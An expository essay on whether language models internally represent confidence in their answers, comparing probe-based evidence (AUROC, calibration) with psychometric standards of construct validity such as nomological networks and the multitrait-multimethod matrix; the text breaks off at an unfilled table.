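# Do language models represent their own confidence? Construct validity and the evidence from probes

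## What is being claimed when a model is said to represent its confidence?

A language model's wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones, so an internal sign of how likely each answer is to be right would be useful. Researchers have looked for such a sign since at least 2022. They usually record the numbers a model computes while it processes a question, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the model's answer is correct. These probes often do well, and many papers conclude from this that the model represents its own confidence. Whether that follows depends on what "represents its own confidence" means, and people use the phrase in at least three different ways.

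This example will be used throughout. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) asked a model, "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" Suppose a model correctly answers "Idaho". What would it take for that model to be confident in its answer?

### From text to a probe

The model cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a position in the text, and at each position the model keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, which it revises in a series of steps, the layers. Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the revision at layer $\ell$ as a sum:

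$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}}$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the vector from the layer below. The first added term (from "multi-head attention") brings in information from other positions, and the second (from a "feed-forward network") adds the result of further processing at the same position. These vectors are the model's activations, or hidden states. Anyone reporting a result about activations has to give a layer and a position, such as layer 20 at the last token of the question.

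After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one, called the output distribution. The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out. If "Ida" gets 0.5 and "ho" then gets 0.9, the answer probability of "Idaho" is 0.45.

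A probe sits outside all this. To build one, a researcher lets the model answer a few thousand questions, marks each answer right or wrong, and stores the activation vector from one chosen layer and position. The commonest probe is a logistic regression, which *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$p(z = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

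The probe multiplies each number in the activation vector $h$ by a weight from $w$, sums the results, adds a constant $b$, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. A total of 2 becomes 0.88, 0 becomes 0.5, and −2 becomes 0.12. Training picks the weights that give high outputs for right answers and low outputs for wrong ones, while the language model itself stays frozen. The researcher then tests the probe on questions outside the training set. The target $z$ is correctness, so the only labels used in training are the grader's marks. These labels don't include how sure the model was, and they couldn't, because that is unknown.

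### Scoring a probe

Two properties matter in a score of this kind, and they come apart easily.

One question is whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 and 0.6 to two right answers, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two wrong ones. The right answer scores higher in three of the four right–wrong pairs (all except 0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all four would not change it.

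The other property is calibration, whether the numbers can be taken at face value as probabilities. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a hundred predictions made with confidence 0.8 should include eighty correct ones. To put a figure on the failure they sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

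$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error is the average gap between the share of correct answers and the mean confidence in each bin $B_m$, weighted by the size of the bin. For example, if five of ten answers have confidence 0.9 and three of those are right, the gap in that bin is 0.3. If the other five have confidence 0.5 and two of those are right, the gap is 0.1. The bins are the same size, so the error is the simple average of the two gaps, 0.2.

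A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If it gets 28% of its answers right and assigns a confidence of 0.28 to every answer, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 0.5. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found something close to this in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. They compared stated confidence (what the model replies when asked how sure it is) with sampling agreement (how often repeated answers to one question agree in meaning) on 842 questions. Stated confidence had the lower calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, but only about half the power to separate right answers from wrong ones, because most of its values, after rescaling, were close to the overall success rate.

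### Confidence and the things it resembles

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as an internal estimate of the probability that a decision is correct. This definition is also common in research on human and animal decisions.

Confidence is always confidence in a particular answer. Suppose that, given the model's information, the answer to the rodeo question is Idaho with probability 0.5, Texas with probability 0.3 and Wyoming with probability 0.2. These probabilities describe uncertainty about the world, whether or not the model answers. Its confidence should be 0.5 if it answers "Idaho" but 0.3 if random sampling produces "Texas", even though the probabilities are the same in both cases.

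Confidence is also the model's own estimate, so it can be wrong. A model with high confidence that is usually mistaken still has confidence, but it is badly calibrated. Poor calibration therefore can't refute the claim that a model holds such an estimate. Even a superbly calibrated probe doesn't establish that claim, because the probe could be producing the estimate itself.

Several other quantities tend to rise and fall with confidence, most obviously correctness. The answer "Idaho" is right whether the model retrieved it or made a lucky guess among fifty states. Averaging correctness over many attempts gives a success rate. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), for example, samples twenty answers to each question and calculates the share that are correct. A model's confidence would be an estimate of this rate, but the rate is a fact about the model's performance and would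 exist even if nothing inside the model tracked it.

Question difficulty is another. Few people could name the state, and a stranger who read only the question could predict that most models would struggle. Kumaran and colleagues measure difficulty as the share of twenty runs in which OpenAI's GPT-4o answers the question correctly. Difficulty in this sense is a property of the question, whereas confidence is about one model's answer on one occasion.

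A probe might also pick up familiarity instead of confidence. A model may have processed "rodeo" and "hall of fame" thousands of times in training without storing the founding date, so its answer would be a guess even though the words were familiar. But models are usually more accurate on familiar subjects, so a probe that picked up only familiarity could still score fairly well.

The probability a model assigns to its answer may be a fair stand-in for confidence when the answer is a single token chosen from lettered options, but it is a poor one for free text. The probability of answering Idaho is split among "Idaho", "the state of Idaho" and every other phrasing, and it also depends on how common the words are. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) reports that OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times higher than "The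 world is round and rotates", presumably because people write the first sentence so often.

The last is assent to a statement. A model can rate "The Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was established in 2013" as true even when a user wrote the sentence and the model would never have produced it. A model's assent to its own answer and its confidence in that answer are easy to confuse because they would be the same number for a perfectly coherent reasoner. But a classifier's success at sorting true sentences from false ones does not by itself show anything about the model's own answers in particular.

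### Three claims of rising strength

With these distinctions in hand, "the model represents its confidence" splits into three claims.

The *prediction claim* is that an outside observer can use a model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. For the rodeo question, a probe trained on other questions outputs a score, and such scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance.

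The *estimate claim* is that the model holds an estimate of its own chance of being right. If this is true, some part of the activation is low on the rodeo question because this model is likely to get it wrong, not merely because the question is obscure or its words are rare. The prediction claim doesn't imply this, since difficulty and familiarity also predict correctness.

The *use claim* is that the model acts on the estimate. That is, a low estimate causes the model to decline to answer, hedge or look the matter up, and artificially raising the estimate would make it do these things less. A state is internal confidence in the full sense if both the estimate claim and the use claim hold, so that it tracks the model's chance of being right and later processing uses it as an estimate of that chance.

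*Probes and Validity*, a short online note on probing, similarly ranks findings as decodable, selective or causal. "Decodable" matches the prediction claim. "Selective" means that the probe does better on the real labels than on a matched control, such as random labels. This rules out memorisation as the explanation, but a perfectly selective probe may still be tracking question difficulty. "Causal" means that editing the activations along the probe's direction changes behaviour. This nearly establishes the use claim, but it doesn't show that the signal is confidence, because a model that refuses hard questions because they look hard would also respond to such an edit.

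### How the claims arose

Kadavath and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment on models of up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). In one, they had a model answer a question, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was true or false. They call the probability the model assigns to "true" P(True), and treat it as the model's judgement of its own answer. Without worked examples in the prompt, these probabilities clustered around 50% and were poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, they were reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than answers in general. The experiment didn't use a probe, and it is hard to tell whether the model was judging its own answer or just agreeing with a statement, because, as Kadavath and colleagues point out, the models had no explicit way to tell their own words from anyone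 else's.

The other experiment is closer to today's probes. For each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, the researchers sampled thirty answers from the model. They then trained it, through an extra output, to predict from the question alone what share of those answers were right. They call this prediction P(IK), for "I know". It reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. Without training on other tasks, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic, but only 0.606 on story completion and 0.624 on school mathematics problems.

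On the rodeo question, P(IK) was 18%. Placing a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. We would expect this rise whether P(IK) estimates the model's own chance of answering correctly or how easy the question is in general, because the article makes the question easier for anyone.

Kadavath and colleagues tried to address this problem. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training data, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly.

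On questions that only A answered correctly, A gave an average score of 0.463 and B gave 0.409. On questions that only B answered correctly, B gave 0.477 and A gave 0.408. Each model therefore scored its own successes about six percentage points higher than the other model did. Each model was also trained to predict the other's successes. Training that started from B predicted B's successes better than training that started from A (an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846), but the starting model made no difference for A's successes. This is some evidence for the estimate claim, but not much. Because the training for P(IK) adjusted the whole model, the result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but it is weaker evidence about what the model's activations held before training. These experiments did not address the use claim.

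In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched, without using labels, for a direction in the activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. Using this direction, they answered yes-no questions with 71.2% accuracy on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' ordinary outputs. Although they wrote of "beliefs" and "knowledge", they measured the truth of statements and did not test any of the three claims about a model's own answers.

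Azaria and Mitchell returned to using labels, with 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network on a model's activations for five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. The same classifier on top of BERT, an older language model, reached only 54%, so the wording probably did not reveal which sentences were true, though BERT may simply have stored fewer facts.

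Azaria and Mitchell's most relevant evidence on confidence comes from a smaller test on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had itself generated. Accuracy there fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer, and the classifier labelled about 70% of the sentences true when just under half were. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to nearly 0.9 brought the best layer up to 71%. This supports the prediction claim, but more weakly for the model's own sentences than for other people's. Azaria and Mitchell also concluded that language models have an internal representation of accuracy, reasoning that a model needs one to continue a text well. For example, a good continuation of "The sun orbits the Earth" might call this an old misconception. This is a plausible argument for the use claim, but they did not test it. They concede in their limitations section that it may be more useful in practice to detect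 whether the model is sure or unsure, which is a different target from whether the sentence is true.

Some recent work describes its results in stronger terms than its measurements support. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trains a probe on whether final answers are correct, but calls it the "confidence probe" and its outputs confidence scores. This is harmless as shorthand, but it describes a result about prediction in the terms of the estimate claim. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) keeps the two targets separate, fitting one probe to correctness and another to the confidence the model states, using the same activations. Kumaran and colleagues test the use claim directly by altering activations and counting how often the model then declines to answer.

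## What does psychometrics ask of a measurement?

Decades before anyone trained a probe, psychologists were arguing about whether tests measure what they are supposed to measure. Nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly, so a psychologist who builds an anxiety test has to give reasons to think its scores reflect anxiety rather than ambition or a habit of ticking "yes". Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has several accounts of what those reasons should be, and one difference between them matters a good deal for probes.

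### Constructs and the relations that define them

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main new idea, construct validity, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

A test is easiest to validate when the tester wants to predict an outcome that matters for its own sake. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks wants to predict how well they will work. If their scores correlate well with their job performance, he doesn't need a theory of what the test measures. A probe that predicts correctness is a test of this kind, and a high AUROC on new questions is good evidence for the prediction claim.

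Validating a test is harder when no single outcome adequately defines the attribute it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl call such an attribute a construct. They imagine a "test X" that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. In their example, test X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A test of ambition should have correlated with vocational aims, so test X seems not to measure ambition.

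Cronbach and Meehl hold that explaining what a construct such as anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws link anxiety to other constructs, and some link it to things people can observe. Together the laws form a "nomological network" (from the Greek for "law"). On this view, a score measures anxiety to the extent that it behaves as the network predicts. If the predictions keep failing, the tester has to give up the claim that the score measures anxiety.

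A first network for a model's confidence is easy to draft. Confidence in an answer should:

- rise with the model's success rate on the question, though imperfectly
- correlate with sampling agreement and with stated confidence
- rise when the model reads a relevant document
- make the model less likely to decline to answer
- differ between two models that know different things, even on the same question.

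How easy the question is would satisfy every item on this list except the last, so adding more predictions of the same sort would enlarge the network without much strengthening the case for confidence. The useful predictions are those on which confidence and its rival explanations differ, just as vocational aims distinguished anxiety from ambition.

A correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an intelligence-test item correlating at 0.95 with age among elementary school children would be suspect, because it would measure little besides age. A confidence probe can likewise correlate too highly with correctness. If a model is guessing between two answers, its confidence should be about 0.5 whether or not the guess is correct, so a probe that distinguished correct guesses from incorrect ones would be tracking something other than confidence.

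Cronbach and Meehl wanted validity stated as a degree, and they show how correlations can set rough bounds on it. Suppose we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation is 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variation in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. The same calculation doesn't work for confidence and difficulty, because we don't define those two as independent. A sensible model is less confident in its answers to hard questions, so the theory predicts some correlation.

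Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice on construct validation, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Reliability, and how noise hides agreement

Two measures of the same thing can correlate poorly simply because they are noisy. Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as a stable part $T$ plus random error $E$, and defines reliability as the share of the variation that comes from the stable part:

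$$r_{xx} = \frac{\text{Var}(T)}{\text{Var}(X)}$$

If the errors in two measures are unrelated to each other and to the stable parts, they add to the spread of each score but not to what the scores have in common. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the correlation between the stable parts. Dividing by the square root of the two reliabilities undoes the shrinkage, which is known as attenuation:

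$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\, r_{yy}}}$$

Suppose a probe with reliability 0.8 correlates at 0.30 with a model's stated confidence, which has reliability 0.5. Two measures this noisy could not correlate above about 0.63, the square root of 0.8 × 0.5, even if their stable parts were identical. Dividing 0.30 by 0.63 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.47 between the stable parts.

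The correction only deals with random error. A model that has learned to answer "90% sure" to every history question will do so reliably, and correcting for noise won't remove that pattern. The correction also misleads when the errors in the two measures are correlated. Two probes that read the same activations will share some random errors, so part of their observed correlation comes from shared error, and dividing by the reliabilities inflates that part too.

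Retest reliability is uninformative when the model and the probe are frozen, because running both twice on the same text gives the same number and the reliability is 1. A better check is to train two probes on separate halves of the training questions and correlate their scores on a third set. Rewording the questions is stricter, but it begins to test measurement invariance (whether a score keeps its meaning across wordings) as well as noise. For stated confidence, a researcher can ask the model again in a fresh conversation.

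Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, place reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between attempts to measure the same trait by very similar methods, and validity is agreement between attempts to measure it by very different methods. By that standard, similar scores from two linear probes on neighbouring layers are mostly evidence of reliability, even if a paper presents them as independent confirmation.

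### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire about honesty reflects both people's honesty and how they fill in questionnaires. If two questionnaires correlate, the cause may be the traits or the shared questionnaire format, and no single correlation can show which. Campbell and Fiske therefore propose measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and correlating all the measures with one another.

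Suppose a researcher trains two probes on one model's activations for two thousand questions. The first predicts whether the model's answer is correct, and she calls its output confidence. The second predicts what share of other models answer correctly, which is a measure of difficulty. She also asks the model how sure it is of its answer and, separately, how hard the question would be for other models. She reverses the difficulty scores, so that a high score means an easy question, to keep the correlations positive. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, and all the numbers are invented.

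| *Invented data* | Confidence, probe | Easiness, probe | Confidence, report | Easiness, report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, probe | (0.80) | | | |
| Easiness, probe | 0.70 | (0.80) | | |
| Confidence, report | 0.30 | 0.25 | (0.50) | |
| Easiness, report | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.45 | (0.60) |

Campbell and Fiske first require that different methods of measuring the same trait correlate clearly above zero and strongly enough to justify further study, which is evidence of convergent validity. Here the correlations are 0.30 for confidence and 0.35 for easiness. With two thousand questions, neither is likely to be due to chance, so the probe passes, though the correlations are modest.

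Each of these values should also exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method. The confidence probe correlates at 0.28 with reported easiness, and the easiness probe at 0.25 with reported confidence. The confidence value of 0.30 is barely higher than both. Campbell and Fiske found that published tests frequently failed this requirement, though they admit it seems too obvious to need stating.

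The confidence probe fails the next comparison. A measure should correlate more strongly with a different method's measure of the same trait than with the same method's measure of a different trait. The confidence probe correlates at 0.30 with the model's reported confidence and at 0.70 with the easiness probe. Correcting for noise raises the 0.30 to 0.47, which is still well below even the uncorrected 0.70.

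Campbell and Fiske's remaining requirement is that the traits relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method the tester uses. Two traits, as here, have only one relation between them and so no pattern to compare, and the researcher would have to add at least one more trait, such as familiarity.

The two probes in this example may share something that comes from the method, such as sensitivity to question length. This is more likely than confidence and easiness being nearly the same thing in this model. If they were, the confidence probe should also correlate well with *reported* easiness, but that correlation is 0.28, or about 0.40 after correction. The model's reports may also be poor, which would make a good confidence probe look bad by comparison. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two tests of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct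 itself. Another method, such as sampling agreement, would help locate the fault. If sampling agreement tracked the probe and not the reports, the reports would be the most likely source of the disagreement.

A correlation of 0.30 doesn't by itself invalidate a measure. Some of the best data Campbell and Fiske could find were ratings of 124 clinical psychologists on 22 traits, made by the psychologists themselves, their teammates and assessment staff. Even for the traits with the best results, self-ratings and teammates' ratings correlated at only 0.31 to 0.46. The invented probe fails because 0.70 is so much larger than 0.30.

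Real tests have failed in the same way. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by a word-association test. The association test was very unreliable (0.28), but correcting for noise raises the 0.13 only to about 0.27. The children seem to have been rating how much they liked each other, or something equally general. A 1930s test of "social intelligence" also failed, because its parts correlated with a test of mental alertness at least as well as they did with each other. That left little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability, and there could be equally little reason to think a proposed confidence signal is distinct from question difficulty.

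### The matrix applied to 56 AI benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of analysis on AI systems in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. Seventeen were meant to measure capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 were meant to measure safety concepts such as bias and refusal.

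Benchmarks don't form a neat grid of traits and methods, so the researchers adapted the matrix. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims a common label, ranked the models on each benchmark, and checked whether the rankings agreed more within a label than between labels. They left out eight benchmarks, four because the models' scores were too similar to rank and four because the rankings seemed to depend on how the prompt was formatted, which is a reliability problem.

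Scores on the capability benchmarks correlated with each other almost regardless of label. A reasoning benchmark typically correlated as well with knowledge benchmarks as with other reasoning benchmarks, which in Campbell and Fiske's terms is convergence without discrimination. Safety benchmarks with the same label, however, often correlated weakly or not at all. Desai and colleagues interpret this result cautiously, because a concept like bias may have several parts that don't necessarily vary together.

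They also found strong method effects. They predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a scoring format. Sharing a format had about twice the weight of sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they defined format only by whether another language model did the grading, its weight rose to 0.526 and the weight of concept fell to about zero.

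Confidence research can make particularly good use of a test for whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. BBQ-accuracy, a common measure of bias, uses items like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ-accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A researcher could test a confidence probe the same way, by comparing its average correlation with other measures of confidence to its average correlation with measures of difficulty.

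Some models are better at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues did not remove this general ability before comparing benchmarks, so it may account for much of the agreement between reasoning and knowledge. Easiness could similarly account for agreement between measures of confidence, because most of them will rise on easy questions whatever else they track.

### From a score to a conclusion

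By the 1990s many theorists had stopped treating validity as a property of the test. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defines it as one overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores, and the actions people take on the strength of it. He distinguishes six aspects of that judgement:

- whether the items cover the construct
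- whether people use the expected mental processes to answer them
- whether the scoring fits the construct's structure
- whether the results generalise
- whether the scores relate to other measures as they should
- what consequences follow from using them.

Two kinds of failure apply to all six. A test may be too narrow and leave out part of the construct, as might happen if researchers tried a confidence probe only on one-word trivia answers. Or the scores may contain stable variation unrelated to the construct. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge that demands so much reading that poor readers score badly. Similarly, a probe might give lower scores to correct answers about places with unusual names.

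One could satisfy parts of Messick's list for years without knowing which gap matters most. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offers a more practical procedure, which is to write out the chain of inferences from the observed performance to the conclusion or decision and then check each step. As Kane sees it, an interpretation is valid when its claims are clear and the evidence supports them. Suppose a probe gives 0.2 for the answer "Idaho" to the rodeo question, and an application withholds the answer as a result. The argument might run:

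- Another probe built in the same way would also have given about 0.2.
- The score can be trusted on questions about rodeos, though the training set had few of them.
- The score is low because the model has a low estimate of its own chance of being right.
- Answers with scores this low are wrong often enough to be worth withholding.

A researcher who concludes that a model represents its confidence relies on the assumption about the model's own estimate, which a high AUROC does very little to support. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's method, recommends concentrating the evidence on the most questionable assumptions, which for this conclusion means the one about the model's estimate. A company that only wants to suppress bad answers can drop that assumption, and the rest of the argument still holds.

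### Does the attribute have to exist?

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that most validity theory neglects the simple question of whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They consider a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlations with other attributes are not part of this definition. They want validation research to study how the attribute affects the scores.

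The two views can lead to different conclusions about the same probe. Suppose a probe combines traces of question difficulty, word familiarity and answer length so that its output has every relation that our network predicts for confidence, but the model contains no estimate of its own chance of being right. If confidence is whatever occupies a certain place in the network, the probe measures confidence. On Borsboom and colleagues' view, the probe can't be a valid measure of confidence because the model has none.

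In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) favors nomological networks, at least for capabilities such as reasoning. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow concepts and tasks, such as the Golden Gate Bridge and addition, but he doesn't think this is enough to justify realism about broad capabilities. He also thinks Messick's and Kane's approaches give too little guidance on what the construct is.

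Borsboom's objection to networks is that hardly any psychological term has relations precise enough to determine its meaning. Freiesleben answers that psychologists' networks are thin because it is hard to test the same people on many constructs. It is easy to run another benchmark on the same model, so networks for models could be far richer.

That argument is reasonable when applied to reasoning, but weaker when applied to confidence. Confidence is a single quantity with a known target, the chance that this answer is correct, and it is fairly clear what finding it inside a model would involve. The estimate claim is also a claim that something exists, so a researcher who asserts it has accepted the commitment that Freiesleben hopes to avoid, and can't then claim only that the probe's scores have the right correlations.

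However, the causal definition is too permissive on its own. If confidence moves a probe's score a little and difficulty moves it a lot, the probe literally meets both conditions and counts as a valid measure of confidence, though nobody would want to use it as one. Campbell and Fiske's comparisons are still needed to show how much of the score comes from things other than confidence.

Under the network view, a researcher writes down what confidence should and shouldn't correlate with, then checks. Under the causal view, she needs an experiment. Steering, which means pushing the activations along the probe's direction to see whether behaviour changes, bears on the use claim, but Borsboom and colleagues' condition concerns an earlier link, from the model's confidence to the probe's score. To test that link, she would have to change the model's confidence by some other means and see whether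 the score changes too. For example, she might train the model further on text that gives the founding date of the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. This should make the model surer of its answer without making the question any easier for other models. The training would also make the words more familiar, so she would want a comparison model trained on similar text without the date.

### What changes when the test-taker is a model

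Psychologists can rarely intervene this directly. Cronbach and Meehl mention one case, in which the psychologist Porteus found that patients who had had brain surgery did worse on his maze test but not on ordinary verbal tests. He took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planning. Someone working with an open model can change its activations far more precisely, observe the effect and then undo the change, thousands of times in an afternoon. Messick thought that manipulations and direct study of the processes behind test answers were probably more informative than correlations, and both are easy to do with models.

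Researchers can also give a model far more items than they can give a person, who tires after a few hundred questions and remembers them the next day. A model can answer fifty thousand and start afresh each time. This makes it practical to estimate reliabilities properly and to collect enough examples of rare cases, such as easy questions on which a model has low confidence.

Independent models are much scarcer. The 53 models in Desai and colleagues' study came from only 31 families, and models from one family tend to succeed and fail together. The researchers therefore resampled whole families to calculate the uncertainty in their correlations. Studies of confidence usually correlate scores across questions within a single model, whereas Campbell and Fiske correlated scores across people. With ten thousand questions, researchers can estimate a correlation in one model to within about 0.02,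 but they can't tell whether it would hold in another model. Adding three more sizes of the same model helps less than it appears to, because the developer probably trained them all on much the same data.

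## Why is predicting correct answers not the same as measuring confidence?

A probe might give the answer "Idaho" a score of 0.2 because the model represents a low estimate of its own chance of being right and the probe has found it. The probe might instead have learned from the grader's marks that activations like these usually go with wrong answers. Either explanation could produce the same AUROC and calibration.

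### What training makes a probe do

To train a probe, researchers usually choose the weights that give the lowest log loss. If the probe outputs $p$ for an answer, the loss is $-\log p$ when the answer is right and $-\log(1-p)$ when it is wrong, so a confident mistake is expensive. Suppose many training answers share the same activations, and a share $q$ of them are right. The average loss on those answers is

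$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With $q = 0.8$, an output of 0.8 costs 0.500 on average, while 0.7 costs 0.526 and 0.9 costs 0.545. The ideal probe therefore outputs the share of right answers among cases with the same activations, or P(correct | activations). Real activation vectors almost never repeat exactly, so an actual probe approximates this share from similar cases.

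P(correct | activations) is the researcher's best estimate, based on the model's activations, of the probability that the answer is right. The probe's training loss doesn't refer to any estimate held by the model. If the model has one, the probe will probably use it, because it would help predict correctness. Otherwise, the probe will use whatever else predicts the grader's marks. A meteorologist could fit the same kind of regression to barometer readings and rainfall records and get a well-calibrated chance of rain, but nobody would conclude that the barometer holds an estimate of that chance.

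Being able to read correctness from a model's activations doesn't show that the model has worked it out, because activations contain a lot that the model doesn't need. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models encode some properties of their input incidentally. Models given smaller vectors did their main task just as well, but probes for those properties were less accurate. A probe can also succeed by finding something that only correlates with its target. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that failed on negated sentences, apparently because they had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the training data. The same paper points out that failure is more informative than success, because a success establishes only a correlation, while if every probe fails, the information is probably absent.

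*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) contrasts correctness with refusal. A model's computation determines whether it refuses a question, so its late activations must encode that outcome. Correctness depends on the world as well as the answer, and the model need not represent the relation between them.

### A model with no confidence

Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 geography questions and 30 of 100 sports questions, and nothing inside it tracks how likely it is to be right. Its activations still differ between the two topics, since it could hardly produce sensible answers otherwise. A probe trained to predict correctness uses this difference to output 0.8 for every geography answer and 0.3 for every sports answer.

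The probe is perfectly calibrated. To get its AUROC, we compare each of the 110 right answers with each of the 90 wrong ones, which makes 9,900 pairs:

- In 5,600 pairs (80 × 70), a right geography answer scores higher than a wrong sports answer.
- In 600 pairs (30 × 20), a right sports answer scores lower than a wrong geography answer.
- In the other 3,700 pairs, both answers are on the same topic and tie. Ties count as half, which adds 1,850.

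The AUROC is (5,600 + 1,850) / 9,900, or about 0.75. The numbers 0.8 and 0.3 come from the grader's marks and appear nowhere in the model. The activations supply only the topic.

Suppose we then trained the model on sports until it got 80% of those questions right too. An internal estimate of its chances of being right should rise. But the questions would still be about sports, so if the topic signal stayed the same, the old probe would still give these answers 0.3.

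Something similar happens in real data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* used three categories of question, with success rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%. A probe on the activations predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best baseline built from features of the prompt, a gap that could be noise. Still, the two-topic model is an extreme case, because its probe gives every answer to a question the same score. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a signal that separated right from wrong answers to the same question, even though question features predicted correctness across questions about as well as activations did.

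### Why good calibration is weak evidence

The Brier score, a common measure of how good a set of probabilities is, is the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The meteorologist Murphy split it into three parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Suppose we group $n$ answers by their score, so that group $m$ has $n_m$ answers with score $p_m$, of which a share $\bar z_m$ are right. If $\bar z$ is the share right overall, then

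$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_m n_m (p_m - \bar z_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_m n_m (\bar z_m - \bar z)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar z(1-\bar z)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Reliability here means calibration error, not reliability in the psychological testing sense, so lower is better. Resolution is how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall success rate, so the choice of scores doesn't affect it.

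Here are three ways to score the answers of the two-topic model. The uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.248, in each case.

| Score for geography / sports | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
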